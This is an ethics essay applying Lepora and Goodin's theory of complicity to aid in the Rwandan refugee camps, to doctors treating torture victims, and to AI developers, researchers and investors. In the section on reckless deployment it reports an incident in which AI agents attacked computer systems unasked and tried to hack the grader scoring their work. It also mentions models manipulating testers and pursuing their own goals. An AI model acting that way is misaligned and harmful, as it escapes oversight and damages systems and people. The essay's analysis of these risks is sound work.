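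Aid agencies organised the camps like Rwanda's local government, which left the old officials in charge. These officials drew up the lists of people entitled to food, and MSF's vaccination records showed that they had greatly exaggerated the numbers. In June 1994 the lists for Benaco, a camp in Tanzania, included 340,000 people. If the true figure was, say, 240,000, the officials had 100,000 spare rations at every distribution to sell or give to their fighters. They also threatened refugees who wanted to go home, and used the camps as bases for their effort to retake Rwanda.

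Lepora and Goodin take the principal wrongdoing to be the use of these civilians as human shields for the perpetrators of the genocide. They sort the people and organisations involved roughly as follows:

| Group | Class | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the army and militias | Co-principals | Co-operation | They made the plan and carried it out, though they didn't all do the same things |
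| Radio journalists | Co-principals | Co-operation | They approved of the plan and spread propaganda to help it work |
| The self-proclaimed government in exile | Co-principals | Collusion | Its members helped, at least implicitly, to make and carry out the plan, and profited from it |
| The Zairian government | Contributor | Collaboration | It let the perpetrators in with heavy weapons and made it easier for them to buy more |
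| Aid organisations and UN agencies | Contributors | Complicity simpliciter | They knowingly gave the camp leaders supplies and recognition |
| Refugees | Mixed | Perhaps consorting or connivance | They lived among the perpetrators, and some took part in abuses inside the camps |

The journalists' classification as co-operators is doubtful. Broadcasting propaganda looks like a contribution, as Zaire's help was, because it doesn't itself use anyone as a shield. Lepora and Goodin seem to call the journalists co-operators because the journalists approved of the plan, but approval belongs under shared purpose and shouldn't decide a person's class. The journalists do illustrate another part of the framework well. Lepora and Goodin think the journalists' propaganda helped about as much in the camps as during the genocide, but that they were less to blame for it in the camps because using people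 as shields is less bad than genocide.

Lepora and Goodin are reluctant to blame any refugee whom the militias would almost certainly have killed for resisting. They would blame the refugees much more if the refugees could have walked away without loss or risk.

Lepora and Goodin spend longest on the aid organisations. Giving people food and medicine is not part of abusing them, so the organisations were not co-principals. Connivance looks more plausible, and they quote a nurse who said "I close my eyes and I treat people". But the organisations as a whole knew that their help would have to go through the camp leaders, and knew or should have known that the leaders would take some of it and use it to tighten their hold on the refugees. Most did not even express disapproval. The organisations therefore did more than overlook the abuse, and Lepora and Goodin settle on complicity simpliciter.

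This seems right about the organisations, but it is hard to see why the nurse should be judged differently. If her organisation's medical care strengthened the camp leaders, her own work was a small part of that care, whether or not she ignored the wrongdoing. "Connivance" describes her attitude well, but she also contributed.

### The decision that mattered most

Lepora and Goodin call one act, setting up the camps without separating fighters from civilians, definitely essential. If the UN had kept the militias out, as international law required, militia leaders could not have used positions of authority inside the camps to divert aid or hide behind the people there.

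The decision was also very hard to reverse. Everybody who entered a camp automatically became a refugee, with legal protection against being sent home. People who have committed war crimes are not supposed to get that status, but the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, did not apply the exclusion. When security got worse, UNHCR hired 300 people with powers of arrest, but let the camp leaders choose them. In November 1994 the aid organisations in Zaire asked the UN Security Council for an international police force to separate the perpetrators from the refugees, but Binet recounts that the request failed.

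Aid workers were agonising over whether to keep handing out food, but a decision in the first days of the camps had done far more to put the killers in control. This is probably the most useful result of applying the framework, because anyone setting up a camp in similar circumstances can learn from it.

"Definitely essential" may still be too strong. The Rwandan army controlled many of these civilians before the camps existed. In April 1994 it held a crowd at the Tanzanian border for several days before letting them cross. If the UN had turned the fighters away, they might have kept civilians around them somewhere else. The fighters certainly needed admission to divert aid from inside the camps, but perhaps not to use people as shields.

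Responsibility is also hard to assign because the people who set up the camps often understood the least. Nicolas de Torrenté, who worked for MSF in Tanzania, told Binet that he had shaken hands with a mayor who was a notorious killer. He could see that the refugees were remarkably well organised, but did not realise there were killers among them. With 170,000 people crossing the border in one day, this ignorance seems forgivable. It was much less forgivable by 11 June, when *Le Monde* reported that UNHCR was paying local officials $24 a month as assistants, although Tutsi survivors had implicated some of them in the massacres. A UNHCR spokesperson replied that they were "innocent until proven otherwise". Like the lifeguard, UNHCR also had a special duty, in its case to keep war criminals from getting refugee status, and this makes its failure worse.

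So the contributors made their largest contribution when they knew least. By the time everybody knew who was running the camps, each new delivery of food mattered less, and the original mistake was almost impossible to undo. Because the formula multiplies contribution by responsibility, it sensibly allows a disastrous early decision to carry little blame and later deliveries to carry some, even though they changed less.

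### Why some of the aid was still right

In July 1994 cholera broke out among the refugees in Zaire. Lepora and Goodin think providing food and water during the epidemic was at most potentially essential to the abuse of civilians, depending on whether the militias could ever have needed the supplies they diverted.

Every option open to the organisations was wrong in some way, and leaving would have abandoned people in extreme distress. Lepora and Goodin think that when every option is wrong, it is best to choose by the consequences. They conclude that medical and logistical help at the height of the epidemic was right, because the good it did outweighed the contribution to the militias. They deny that the organisations had to refuse to help for the sake of their own moral integrity. But they think aid organisations should stay away when the harm from their complicity would outweigh the benefit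 of their help.

The epidemic matters to this argument because it made the aid so valuable to the refugees. A drip can save a child from cholera but is of little use to a militia. A month's surplus grain is easier to sell, and fewer people will die without it once the epidemic is over. Lepora and Goodin do not work out when the balance between helping refugees and helping militias changed.

The balance also depends on whom we count. In *The ethics of compromise*, a commentary on the part of Lepora and Goodin's book about compromise, Jonathan Marks (2017) warns that focusing on the inner conflict of the person who compromises can lead us to neglect other people affected. Marks worries, for example, that secret settlements with oil and gas companies may hide threats to public health. In the camps, the people most easily forgotten were those still in Rwanda. The camp leaders were openly planning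 to go back and finish the genocide, so aid that strengthened them endangered people who would receive none of it.

In a 2017 reply to their commentators, Lepora and Goodin accept such cautions as "all well taken". Their framework can account for this one, because it counts all the consequences of a contribution, including those that come through the wrongdoer's actions. But they defined the principal wrongdoing as the abuse of the refugees. If we define it as preparing another genocide, it is far worse, and the case for staying after the epidemic is much weaker.

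### The prisoner who needs a doctor

The case of the tortured patient comes from Lepora and Millum's 2011 paper, and Lepora (2013) returns to it in a chapter of *Individual Complicity*. Interrogators have beaten a prisoner badly and send for a doctor. His chances are poor unless he gets expert treatment at once, but the doctor expects the interrogators to torture him again if he recovers. Codes of medical ethics forbid her to take any part in torture but also tell her to act in her patient's interests, so she may be unable to obey them fully whatever she does.

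Lepora and Millum grade complicity on two dimensions. One is assistance, meaning how much someone can expect their actions to help the wrongdoer. They compare two psychologists who each examine a prisoner and write notes, knowing that his torturers will read them. One records that he is terrified of spiders, and the other writes only that he has an anxiety disorder. Both notes are accurate, but the note about spiders is much more useful to a torturer, who might lock the prisoner in a box with insects.

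The other dimension is shared intention. If the doctor treats the prisoner simply because he asks her to, and would have followed his wishes even if the authorities had wanted something else, Lepora and Millum call her "minimally complicit". Another doctor might give the same treatment because she is paid to, and protest that she never wanted anybody tortured. Lepora and Millum find this defence insincere. She can earn her pay only by carrying out her superiors' orders, so she intends to help them torture, even if money is her ultimate goal.

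Calling the doctor who follows the prisoner's wishes "minimally" complicit seems too mild. If he would otherwise be too ill to interrogate, the next session of torture depends on her treatment and follows almost directly from it, and she can't undo his recovery. Her contribution could hardly be stronger by the measures of centrality, proximity and reversibility, and the wrong is a terrible one. Lepora and Goodin insist that good intentions don't protect people from blame for what they bring about. It would be better to say that she faces a serious charge, and that the prisoner's request may be an excellent defense.

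The earlier paper also differs from the book over whether complicity needs any causal contribution. Lepora and Millum say that a doctor who agrees to attend a waterboarding session is complicit even if she never intervenes, because her presence looks like an endorsement. On the book's definition, she is complicit only if her presence might contribute to the torture, perhaps by reassuring the interrogators that they could safely go further. It often would, so the two accounts will usually agree about her.

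### What the prisoner wants

Lepora and Millum think the doctor has to find out what the beaten prisoner wants before she decides whether to treat him. Only he can say whether he would prefer to live and face more torture, or to escape it at a greater risk of dying. If he is unconscious, she should do what seems medically best for him and ask him when he wakes.

Lepora and Millum argue that even a prisoner under this much coercion may be capable of an autonomous choice, and that denying this confuses autonomy with liberty. The prisoner has almost no liberty, because he can't carry out most of his decisions, but he may still be able to think about his situation and decide what matters to him. Denying him a say in his treatment would remove one of the few things he still controls.

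The patient's wishes help to justify the treatment. They also give the doctor a reason to treat him that has nothing to do with her employers, so she shares their intentions to a lesser degree. The formula for pro tanto blame includes only this second effect.

The doctor should also consider the consequences for herself and for society. Lepora and Millum give no weight to a promotion. They think a credible threat to kill her or her family might excuse her, but a moderate risk would not. If a boycott by doctors would foreseeably reduce torture, she has a reason to refuse. But she will often have no real evidence that refusing would achieve anything, and then she shouldn't neglect a patient who needs her now.

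If a doctor decides to treat a torture victim, she should help the torturers as little as possible. They might want a certificate of fitness for a man with a weak heart, so that they can adjust the torture to his health. Without a certificate they might kill him, and he tells her that he wants to live. Lepora and Millum would have her describe the risks to his life and leave out anything else the torturers could use, such as his fear of death. She can also secretly collect evidence for investigators.

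They conclude that a doctor is sometimes right to be complicit in torture. Even so, they would keep the flat prohibition in the professional codes, because it condemns torture clearly and gives doctors a rule to cite when they refuse. They would make allowances when enforcing it, and they suggest a confidential international body to which doctors could report what they had done and why. Keeping a rule that they think good doctors should sometimes break is a little awkward, but it is probably better than writing in exceptions, which interrogators would quickly learn to use.

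In *Complicity and torture*, Henry Shue (2017) is persuaded that complicity can be right when it reduces victims' suffering, but doubts that this applies to torture as the CIA has practised it. The CIA's methods aim to make prisoners regress until they comply. If the methods work, a doctor can't rely on what a prisoner says to reflect the prisoner's own wishes.

Lepora and Goodin accept that a prisoner in this state might fail the usual tests of capacity, but deny that this is a reason to ignore his request for treatment. Ignoring it would abandon him completely. It might also reinforce the torturers' message that he is a helpless child, which would make the refusal a form of complicity too. The doctor also can't use the normal substitutes for consent, because she can't consult his family or be sure what is in his best interests when treating him may lead to more torture.

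This shows that refusing is no safer than agreeing, but it doesn't restore the authority of the patient's request. If the torture produced that request, following it doesn't fully respect his autonomy. The doctor can still claim that she isn't acting for the torturers' reasons, because that depends on her motives, not his state of mind. But she has lost much of her justification and has to guess what he would have wanted.

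Shue also argues that the authorities would prevent any prisoner from building a stable relationship with one doctor, because disorientation is part of the method. The evidence is mixed. Lepora and Millum cite records from Guantanamo Bay in which a doctor examined one prisoner more than twenty-five times and talked to him during over half of those examinations. The doctor therefore had the chance to ask him questions, but may not have had enough contact to trust his answers.

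Shue's remaining objection is harder to meet. He thinks the regime's control is so complete that the doctor can't act independently even if she knows what the prisoner wants. She needs some freedom to leave a detail out of a certificate or give a treatment that nobody ordered. If she has none, the framework may excuse her for what she does in the cell, but the important question was whether to take the post, and she needed to ask it while she could still decline.

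### Staying or leaving

Calain admits that using aid work to illustrate theories of complicity may be disconcerting. But he points to growing research showing that aid workers often face ethical problems, some of which leave them with a distressing sense of complicity. A careful account of degrees of complicity could help these workers, since many have done much less than the word suggests.

*Weight(s) of complicity* (Walker and London, 2019) responds to an argument by Buth and colleagues that worries about complicity often stifle debate and encourage "moral narcissism", which is caring more about being, or looking, morally clean than about the people who need help. For example, an organisation might leave a camp to avoid being seen to feed killers, even though the refugees would be much better off if it stayed.

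Walker and London reply that ignoring complicity can encourage a different kind of moral narcissism, presumably in people so sure of their own goodness that they stop asking what others do with their help. They distinguish risks to the people whom the wrongdoing may harm, to the integrity of the organisation and its staff, and to public trust in the organisation. They doubt that there is a single best way to balance these risks, and suggest that it might be better to have a variety of organisations that weigh them differently.

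MSF's sections also responded in different ways. Binet describes how staff from all of them were revolted by the killers' control of the camps but could not agree on what to do. The French section left Zaire in November 1994 and Tanzania in December, because the medical emergency was over and it refused to legitimise the perpetrators or strengthen them with more supplies. The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed, because the refugees still needed help and there were still things to try. The Belgians worked to reduce the leaders' control over the aid, and the Dutch documented what was happening to press governments to act. In July 1995, with little improvement, the Belgian and Dutch sections decided to leave as well.

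The French section cared about what its presence implied, but it was also worried about the power its supplies gave the killers over the refugees, so it would be unfair to call it narcissistic. Having some sections leave while others stayed also had advantages, since the French could explain publicly why they had gone while their colleagues went on treating patients.

The disadvantage is that the camp leaders could still get supplies from whoever stayed. If the leaders needed food from only two of the five organisations present, no single organisation would be necessary, and each could claim that its contribution hardly mattered. The organisations could remove this excuse by deciding together, but then they would lose the variety that Walker and London want.

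Lepora and Goodin's framework could have settled part of the argument within MSF. The sections could have agreed that they were contributors rather than co-principals, that they knew what the camp leaders were doing, and that the failure to keep the fighters out had mattered more than any later delivery. They would still have had to predict whether the Belgian and Dutch efforts would work, which nobody knew in November 1994. Even if they had known, they would have had to decide how far they were willing to strengthen the killers to keep treating the people the killers controlled.

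## What wrong AI developers might be committing, and who commits it

MSF's sections disagreed about whether to stay in the camps, but none of them doubted that the camp leaders were doing wrong. People don't agree on whether AI developers are doing wrong. We have to say what wrong the developers might be committing before we can grade anyone's complicity in it, because the principal wrongdoer depends on which wrong we mean.

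People who fear a catastrophe might accuse a developer of either of these:

- *Risk imposition* is exposing people to a serious risk of catastrophe without their agreement. A developer commits it now, by building ever more capable models, even if no catastrophe follows.
- *Reckless deployment* is putting a dangerous system to use without adequate safeguards, when the developer knows or should know of the danger. This would be a later act, and it may never happen.

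### Risk imposition

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it starts to lift and asks his passengers whether he should jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but would have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse. Häggström thinks the leaders of AI companies are gambling with eight billion lives and have asked hardly anyone. He concludes that it is "morally impermissible" to go on building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't one day kill us all.

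If the driver jumped without asking and landed safely, he would still have wronged his passengers. Häggström compares this to the Manhattan Project, whose physicists wondered whether the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and thought ignition very unlikely, but called for further work. The test went ahead in July 1945. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge didn't know that at the time.

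Häggström doesn't say how high a risk is too high. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people would mean 8,000 deaths on average, but he hesitates to rely on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI, because AI might also save us from other disasters. Häggström, who puts the present risk in double digits, warns developers against allowing themselves 2 percent for every new model, because after 35 releases the chance of extinction would be about 51 percent. We therefore have to judge the risk of AI development as a whole, and then ask how much of it one company adds.

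It is also hard to say what would count as agreement. If every person had a veto, no large engineering project could go ahead, so Häggström asks for democratic consent instead. That would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he finds neither condition met at present. Citing coverage of American polling in 2023 and British polling in 2025, he thinks that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. Polls don't amount to democratic consent, and people who want AI to slow down may still vote on other issues, but such results make it hard for a company to assume that the public agrees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

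Facing the same danger as everyone else doesn't entitle executives to take the risk, though they might argue that it does, just as the taxi driver's own danger doesn't entitle him to jump. Douglas et al. (2025) distinguish the people who decide on a risk, those who benefit from it and those who are exposed to it. An AI executive is in all three groups, while most other people are exposed and may benefit but don't decide.

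### Reckless deployment

Someone can reject that charge and still object to what a developer might do later. A chemical company that builds a factory beside a town wrongs the townspeople if it starts production after its own engineers have warned that a valve is faulty, but not if it refuses to start until the valves work. Amodei's proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential* fit this view. He compares the most capable models to aeroplanes and wants governments to be able to block their release if they fail safety tests.

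It is difficult to decide when deployment begins. A developer's own testers have to use a model before anybody knows whether it is safe, and Häggström worries that a sufficiently persuasive model could manipulate them. Amodei describes an incident in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack into the grader scoring their work. Nobody was hurt, but he thinks a more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage. "Deployment" should therefore include running a system inside the company. If it also included training, building a model would again be part of the wrong.

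Some critics have different wrongs in mind. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wants us to focus on data centres and AI used in war. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill each other. If that is the wrong, the people who use AI this way are the principals, and the developer is a contributor, like a dealer who sells an assassin a rifle.

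### The company, its leaders and its builders

The table shows how the choice of wrong changes the way we sort people.

| Who | Risk imposition | Reckless deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Principal now | Principal if it deploys recklessly |
| Executives who make the plan | Co-principals | Co-principals if they order or approve the deployment |
| The board | Co-principal if it approves the building, contributor if it only fails to stop it | Co-principal if it approves the deployment, contributor if it only fails to stop it |
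| People who build the models | Possibly co-principals | Contributors at some distance |
| A government that could stop the company but doesn't | Contributor | Contributor |

The company is the clearest principal on either account, because it can do things that no employee can do alone. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's decision to delay the first, general stage of training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. A researcher who thought the company was moving too fast could have refused to work on that model but could not have postponed its training.

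Blaming the company shouldn't excuse everyone inside it. When many people contribute to a harm, each can blame the others, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. *Excuses, excuses* (2025), a paper on the moral agency of AI developers, cites studies in which developers saw themselves as responsible for more than their assigned role. The same studies suggest developers lack a professional community that could examine their choices.

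The plan-makers decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it. They are usually the chief executive and a few senior colleagues. If the plan is wrong, they are co-principals, and so is a board that knowingly approves it. A board that could have stopped the plan but never asked about it is more like the bank guard who doesn't press the alarm. Like the guard, it has a special duty to act, because oversight is its job. Governments may also have failed in a duty. Fortune (2026) reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell considers it a total dereliction of duty for governments to let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth."

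The two accounts differ most over the people who build the models. If building dangerous models is itself the wrong, a researcher who trains one commits it and is fully responsible for it. If the wrong is a future deployment, the researcher has supplied something that others may later misuse, and executives, testers and perhaps regulators still have choices to make.

Even if risk imposition is the right charge, the builders may not be co-principals. The taxi driver imposes the risk on his passengers, while a mechanic who tuned the engine that morning, knowing what the driver planned, only contributes to it. A researcher is like the driver if a model is dangerous as soon as it exists, and like the mechanic if the danger depends on what the company does with it. It is also hard to believe that a junior engineer should be held responsible for the whole risk. Risk imposition is objectionable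 in large part because a few people decide for everyone else, so the people who decide are most clearly its principals.

### The case that there is no wrong

Saving lives could justify an aid organisation's contribution to the abuse of refugees in the camps, but it could not make the abuse acceptable. The benefits of AI, by contrast, might make it right to build AI, in which case there would be no principal wrongdoing.

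Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI were delayed, some people would die waiting for a cure, and they haven't agreed to the delay, just as the rest of us haven't agreed to the risk of developing AI.

This argument is powerful if the risk is small. Suppose going ahead now, rather than a year later, would save 20 million lives. With eight billion people at stake, going ahead would kill more people than it saved, on average, if it raised the chance of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also thinks the benefits justify accepting some risks, but Revell (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* that he meant misuse, scams and hacks. Scribner (2026) reports in *Sam Altman reveals the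 2 AI threats that scare him most* that he has spoken separately of two ways that AI progress "could go very badly and that we must avoid". Accepting more scams in return for better medicine is very different from risking everyone's life.

Informed people also disagree about whether there is much risk of extinction. Ball rejects the idea, while Hubinger takes it very seriously. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the tacit assumptions behind it. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged each of 24 risks more than 5 percent likely to cause a catastrophe. These figures aren't estimates of extinction, because the risks include unemployment and environmental harm.

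Disagreement is a reason to doubt that developers are imposing a serious risk, but it doesn't make the risk negligible. Someone who thinks the argument for extinction has an 80 percent chance of being mistaken, but implies a 10 percent risk if it is sound, should put the overall risk at about 2 percent. Häggström thinks the burden is on developers to show beforehand that the risk is small. That seems fair, because they propose to expose everyone else to it.

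The best defence of a particular company is that it makes the world safer than it would otherwise be. The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* states a natural conclusion, but one that is less obvious if somebody more careless would build the product instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how developers train, inspect and restrict their models, rather than being fixed, and that a careful company can lead others to copy it. For example, he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build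 AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

If a company actually lowers the total risk, it is hard to see whom it wrongs. But Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Coxon, the researcher who resigned, went further and said that Anthropic was racing because it believed itself the only responsible lab (Chivers 2026, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*). Häggström's history of the industry supports the worry. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic's and xAI's founders later distrusted OpenAI, so each group that thought itself safer added another competitor.

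There are also reasons to doubt that care will be enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger agreed with Coxon and added that Anthropic had no plan yet. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development if it can't control the risks, which makes Amodei's assurance about stopping less comforting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time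 for that agreement.

The argument from the careful developer also can't show that nobody is doing wrong, because it assumes there is a careless developer for the careful one to improve on. At most, it shows that the companies that lower the risk are doing no wrong, and every company has an incentive to count itself among them.

All this makes a good case against the claim that building frontier AI is always wrong, but a weaker case for building it at the present speed. Amodei says that building AI too fast "is reckless" and that the industry must slow down. Altman holds that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). So two of the people most likely to be principals accept a standard that their companies could fail, and the dispute is largely over whether the companies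 are failing it.

### Grading a wrong that may not be one

Lepora and Goodin's method can handle uncertainty about whether a catastrophe will happen, since they judge people by what they could foresee, but we could mistakenly count that uncertainty twice. Suppose a catastrophe has a badness of 1,000 and can result only from a reckless deployment. The company has a 10 percent chance of ever making one, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. If the wrong is reckless deployment, its expected badness is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 10. If the wrong is risk imposition, it is already happening, and its badness is the 1 percent chance of catastrophe times 1,000, which is also 10. Choosing reckless deployment as the wrong therefore doesn't lower the stakes, though it does make the builders contributors. If we choose risk imposition, its badness already reflects how unlikely the catastrophe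 is, so we shouldn't reduce a researcher's blame again for that reason.

Not knowing whether the developer is doing wrong is harder to deal with. It is better to say how much blame someone deserves if the developer is doing wrong, and to keep that condition explicit. Multiplying everyone's blame by the probability of wrongdoing would be like a jury giving a man half the sentence because it was half convinced of his guilt.

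The people we are grading have their own views on whether AI threatens human extinction. Suppose Priya trains models and sincerely rejects the argument that it does. She is to blame only if she could and should have known that her company was doing wrong.

Her sincerity doesn't settle that. If two of ten engineers tell a landlord that his balcony may collapse, he may honestly believe the other eight, but he should still keep his tenants off it until he has had it checked. Priya likewise has to put time and effort into checking her view, and more than Ball does, because she is building the models and he isn't. Häggström's argument rests on the claims that a machine could far surpass us in the abilities it would need to take over, that developers may build one fairly soon, and that it may pursue goals of its own unless somebody prevents it. Priya should be able to say which of these she rejects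 and why. She should also talk to colleagues who study alignment and look at evidence that outsiders can't see. If she has done all this and still disagrees, it is hard to call her ignorance culpable, even if she turns out to be wrong.

Evidence for one danger doesn't prove the others. When Amodei called the risks of AI "undeniable", his main example was cyberattacks, and he said only that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". In 2026, Priya can't reasonably deny the danger of cyberattacks, but she might still doubt that it leads to extinction.

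Executives have a much weaker claim to ignorance. Häggström recalls that Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", that Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25 percent in 2023, and that both signed a public statement on extinction that year. They have to argue instead that the risk is worth taking or that they are reducing it.

That is a moral claim, and people can be sincerely wrong about morality too. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) reports an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. This is only one person's estimate. Anyone who does hold this view may know all the facts and still see nothing wrong in the gamble. Philosophers disagree about whether people deserve blame for a wrong they don't recognise as one. The Internet Encyclopedia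 of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes strong internalism, which ties blame so closely to awareness of wrongdoing that accepting it would mean revising most of our ordinary judgements about blame.

Lepora and Goodin don't go that far. But their test of time and effort works better for facts than for values, because an executive can't settle by research whether a 2 percent chance of extinction is acceptable. The executive can still find out whether the people exposed to that chance accept it, and has little excuse for not asking them.

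## Grading researchers, infrastructure engineers and investors

An executive who goes ahead without asking anybody still needs ideas from capabilities researchers, computers from infrastructure engineers and money from investors. We can grade each of these three groups as low, medium or high on the framework's dimensions, but only after settling what they might be contributing to.

The grades here are for complicity in reckless deployment, including reckless use of a model inside the company. They apply to people who know, or should know, that this might happen. If building dangerous models is itself the wrong, the people who build them have high proximity to it, whatever grade they get below.

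Centrality needs a slightly looser test than before. On the "would it have happened anyway" reading, almost everyone at a large company would score near zero, because the company can do without any one of them. But if safeguards improve with time, someone might prevent the wrong by refusing to contribute, if the refusal would delay a dangerous model by several months. A contribution therefore gets a low grade if withholding it would delay the model by a few hours, a medium grade for days or weeks, and a high grade for months or more. On the "route taken" reading, the grade depends on how likely the dangerous model is to use the contribution. For reversibility, a low grade is the bad one, because it means the effects are hard to undo.

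### What a six-week delay achieves

Anthropic decided to put off training its next model by six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland, who works there. The group thinks this figure is slightly too low. Most of the six weeks isn't lost, because the company's research continues in the meantime, and the training run that starts in January can use what the researchers learn.

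Suppose an engineer refuses to start the run, delaying it by a day until somebody else takes over. If a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by 2.5 days, a one-day delay postpones them by about an hour and a half, so the engineer's centrality is low.

The estimate is much weaker evidence about researchers, since they kept working throughout. Proposals to slow research are better evidence. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own AI research. Lifland predicts that keeping this promise through a period of very rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Larsen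 and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that limiting companies to using 15 percent of their computing for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would gain about a year.

So restricting research seems to achieve more than delaying one training run, although the comparison is a little unfair because the 14-day wait would apply to every new model. All these figures come from the AI Futures Project's work or from Gould and Bostock's use of its model, so they aren't independent of each other.

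Even two or three days might matter. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If an extra year lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and each day of that year helped equally, 2.5 days would save about 550,000 lives on average. The engineer's hour and a half would save about 13,000. Häggström would hesitate to rely on sums like these, but they show why a contribution with low centrality needn't be trivial, since it may be a tiny share of an enormous wrong.

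The two-to-three-day figure leaves out how rivals respond and what Anthropic does with the time, which was supposed to go into security and alignment. If rivals copy the delay, Anthropic's decision will have slowed much more than its own model. This is plausible, since the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had already made commitments about slowing down, which experts assess in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that slower American companies would also leave Chinese companies with weaker models and methods to copy or steal. But a less careful rival might use the six weeks to catch up, and then the delay could do harm.

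Employees can influence such decisions outside their daily work. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. In October, Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's share offering documents, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concluded that the company would not slow down on its own. Anthropic delayed its training run a month later. We can't tell how much the employees' statement contributed to the delay, but an employee who helps persuade a company to wait six weeks has done far more than one who stays at home for a day.

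### Researchers

Two researchers at the same company can deserve very different grades. One leads a team, chooses its projects and finds a training method that the next large model depends on. The other runs experiments the lead assigns.

| | Research lead | Researcher on assigned experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality, "would it have happened anyway" | Medium | Low |
| Centrality, "route taken" | High | Medium |
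| Proximity | Medium | Low |
| Reversibility | Low | Medium |
| Planning role | High | Low |
| Shared purpose | Medium | Low |

Researchers contribute to a dangerous model only to the extent that better methods do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that the pace on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, and that faster growth in the computing used for training did not explain this. That suggests better methods were responsible. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D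 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

But researchers need computers to find better methods, because they have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of this kind of progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes progress about 46 percent faster, doubling computing alone makes it about 37 percent faster, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI. Tadepalli thinks the true share is below half, because a company whose researchers became more productive would also have bought them more computing. On either view, we can't neatly divide progress between ideas and machines.

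We can still use the formula to estimate what one researcher adds. Suppose one of a company's 1,000 equally good researchers leaves and isn't replaced. Research labour falls by 0.1 percent and progress slows by about 0.055 percent, which puts the company about five hours behind after a year. If AI agents were already doing half of the research, the delay would be about two and a half hours. In practice the company would probably hire a replacement, since Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people.

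This is why the researcher on assigned experiments gets a low grade on the "would it have happened anyway" reading. AI systems are making the grade lower still. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) describes a test in which AI models and 24 human experts designed experiments to solve eight open-ended problems in AI research. Reaching the same result with half the computing counted as being twice as good. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, was 2.3 times as good as the best expert attempt, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. Because there were only eight problems, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. Still, it seems that a company can already use AI to replace much of the work of designing experiments for a problem that somebody else has chosen.

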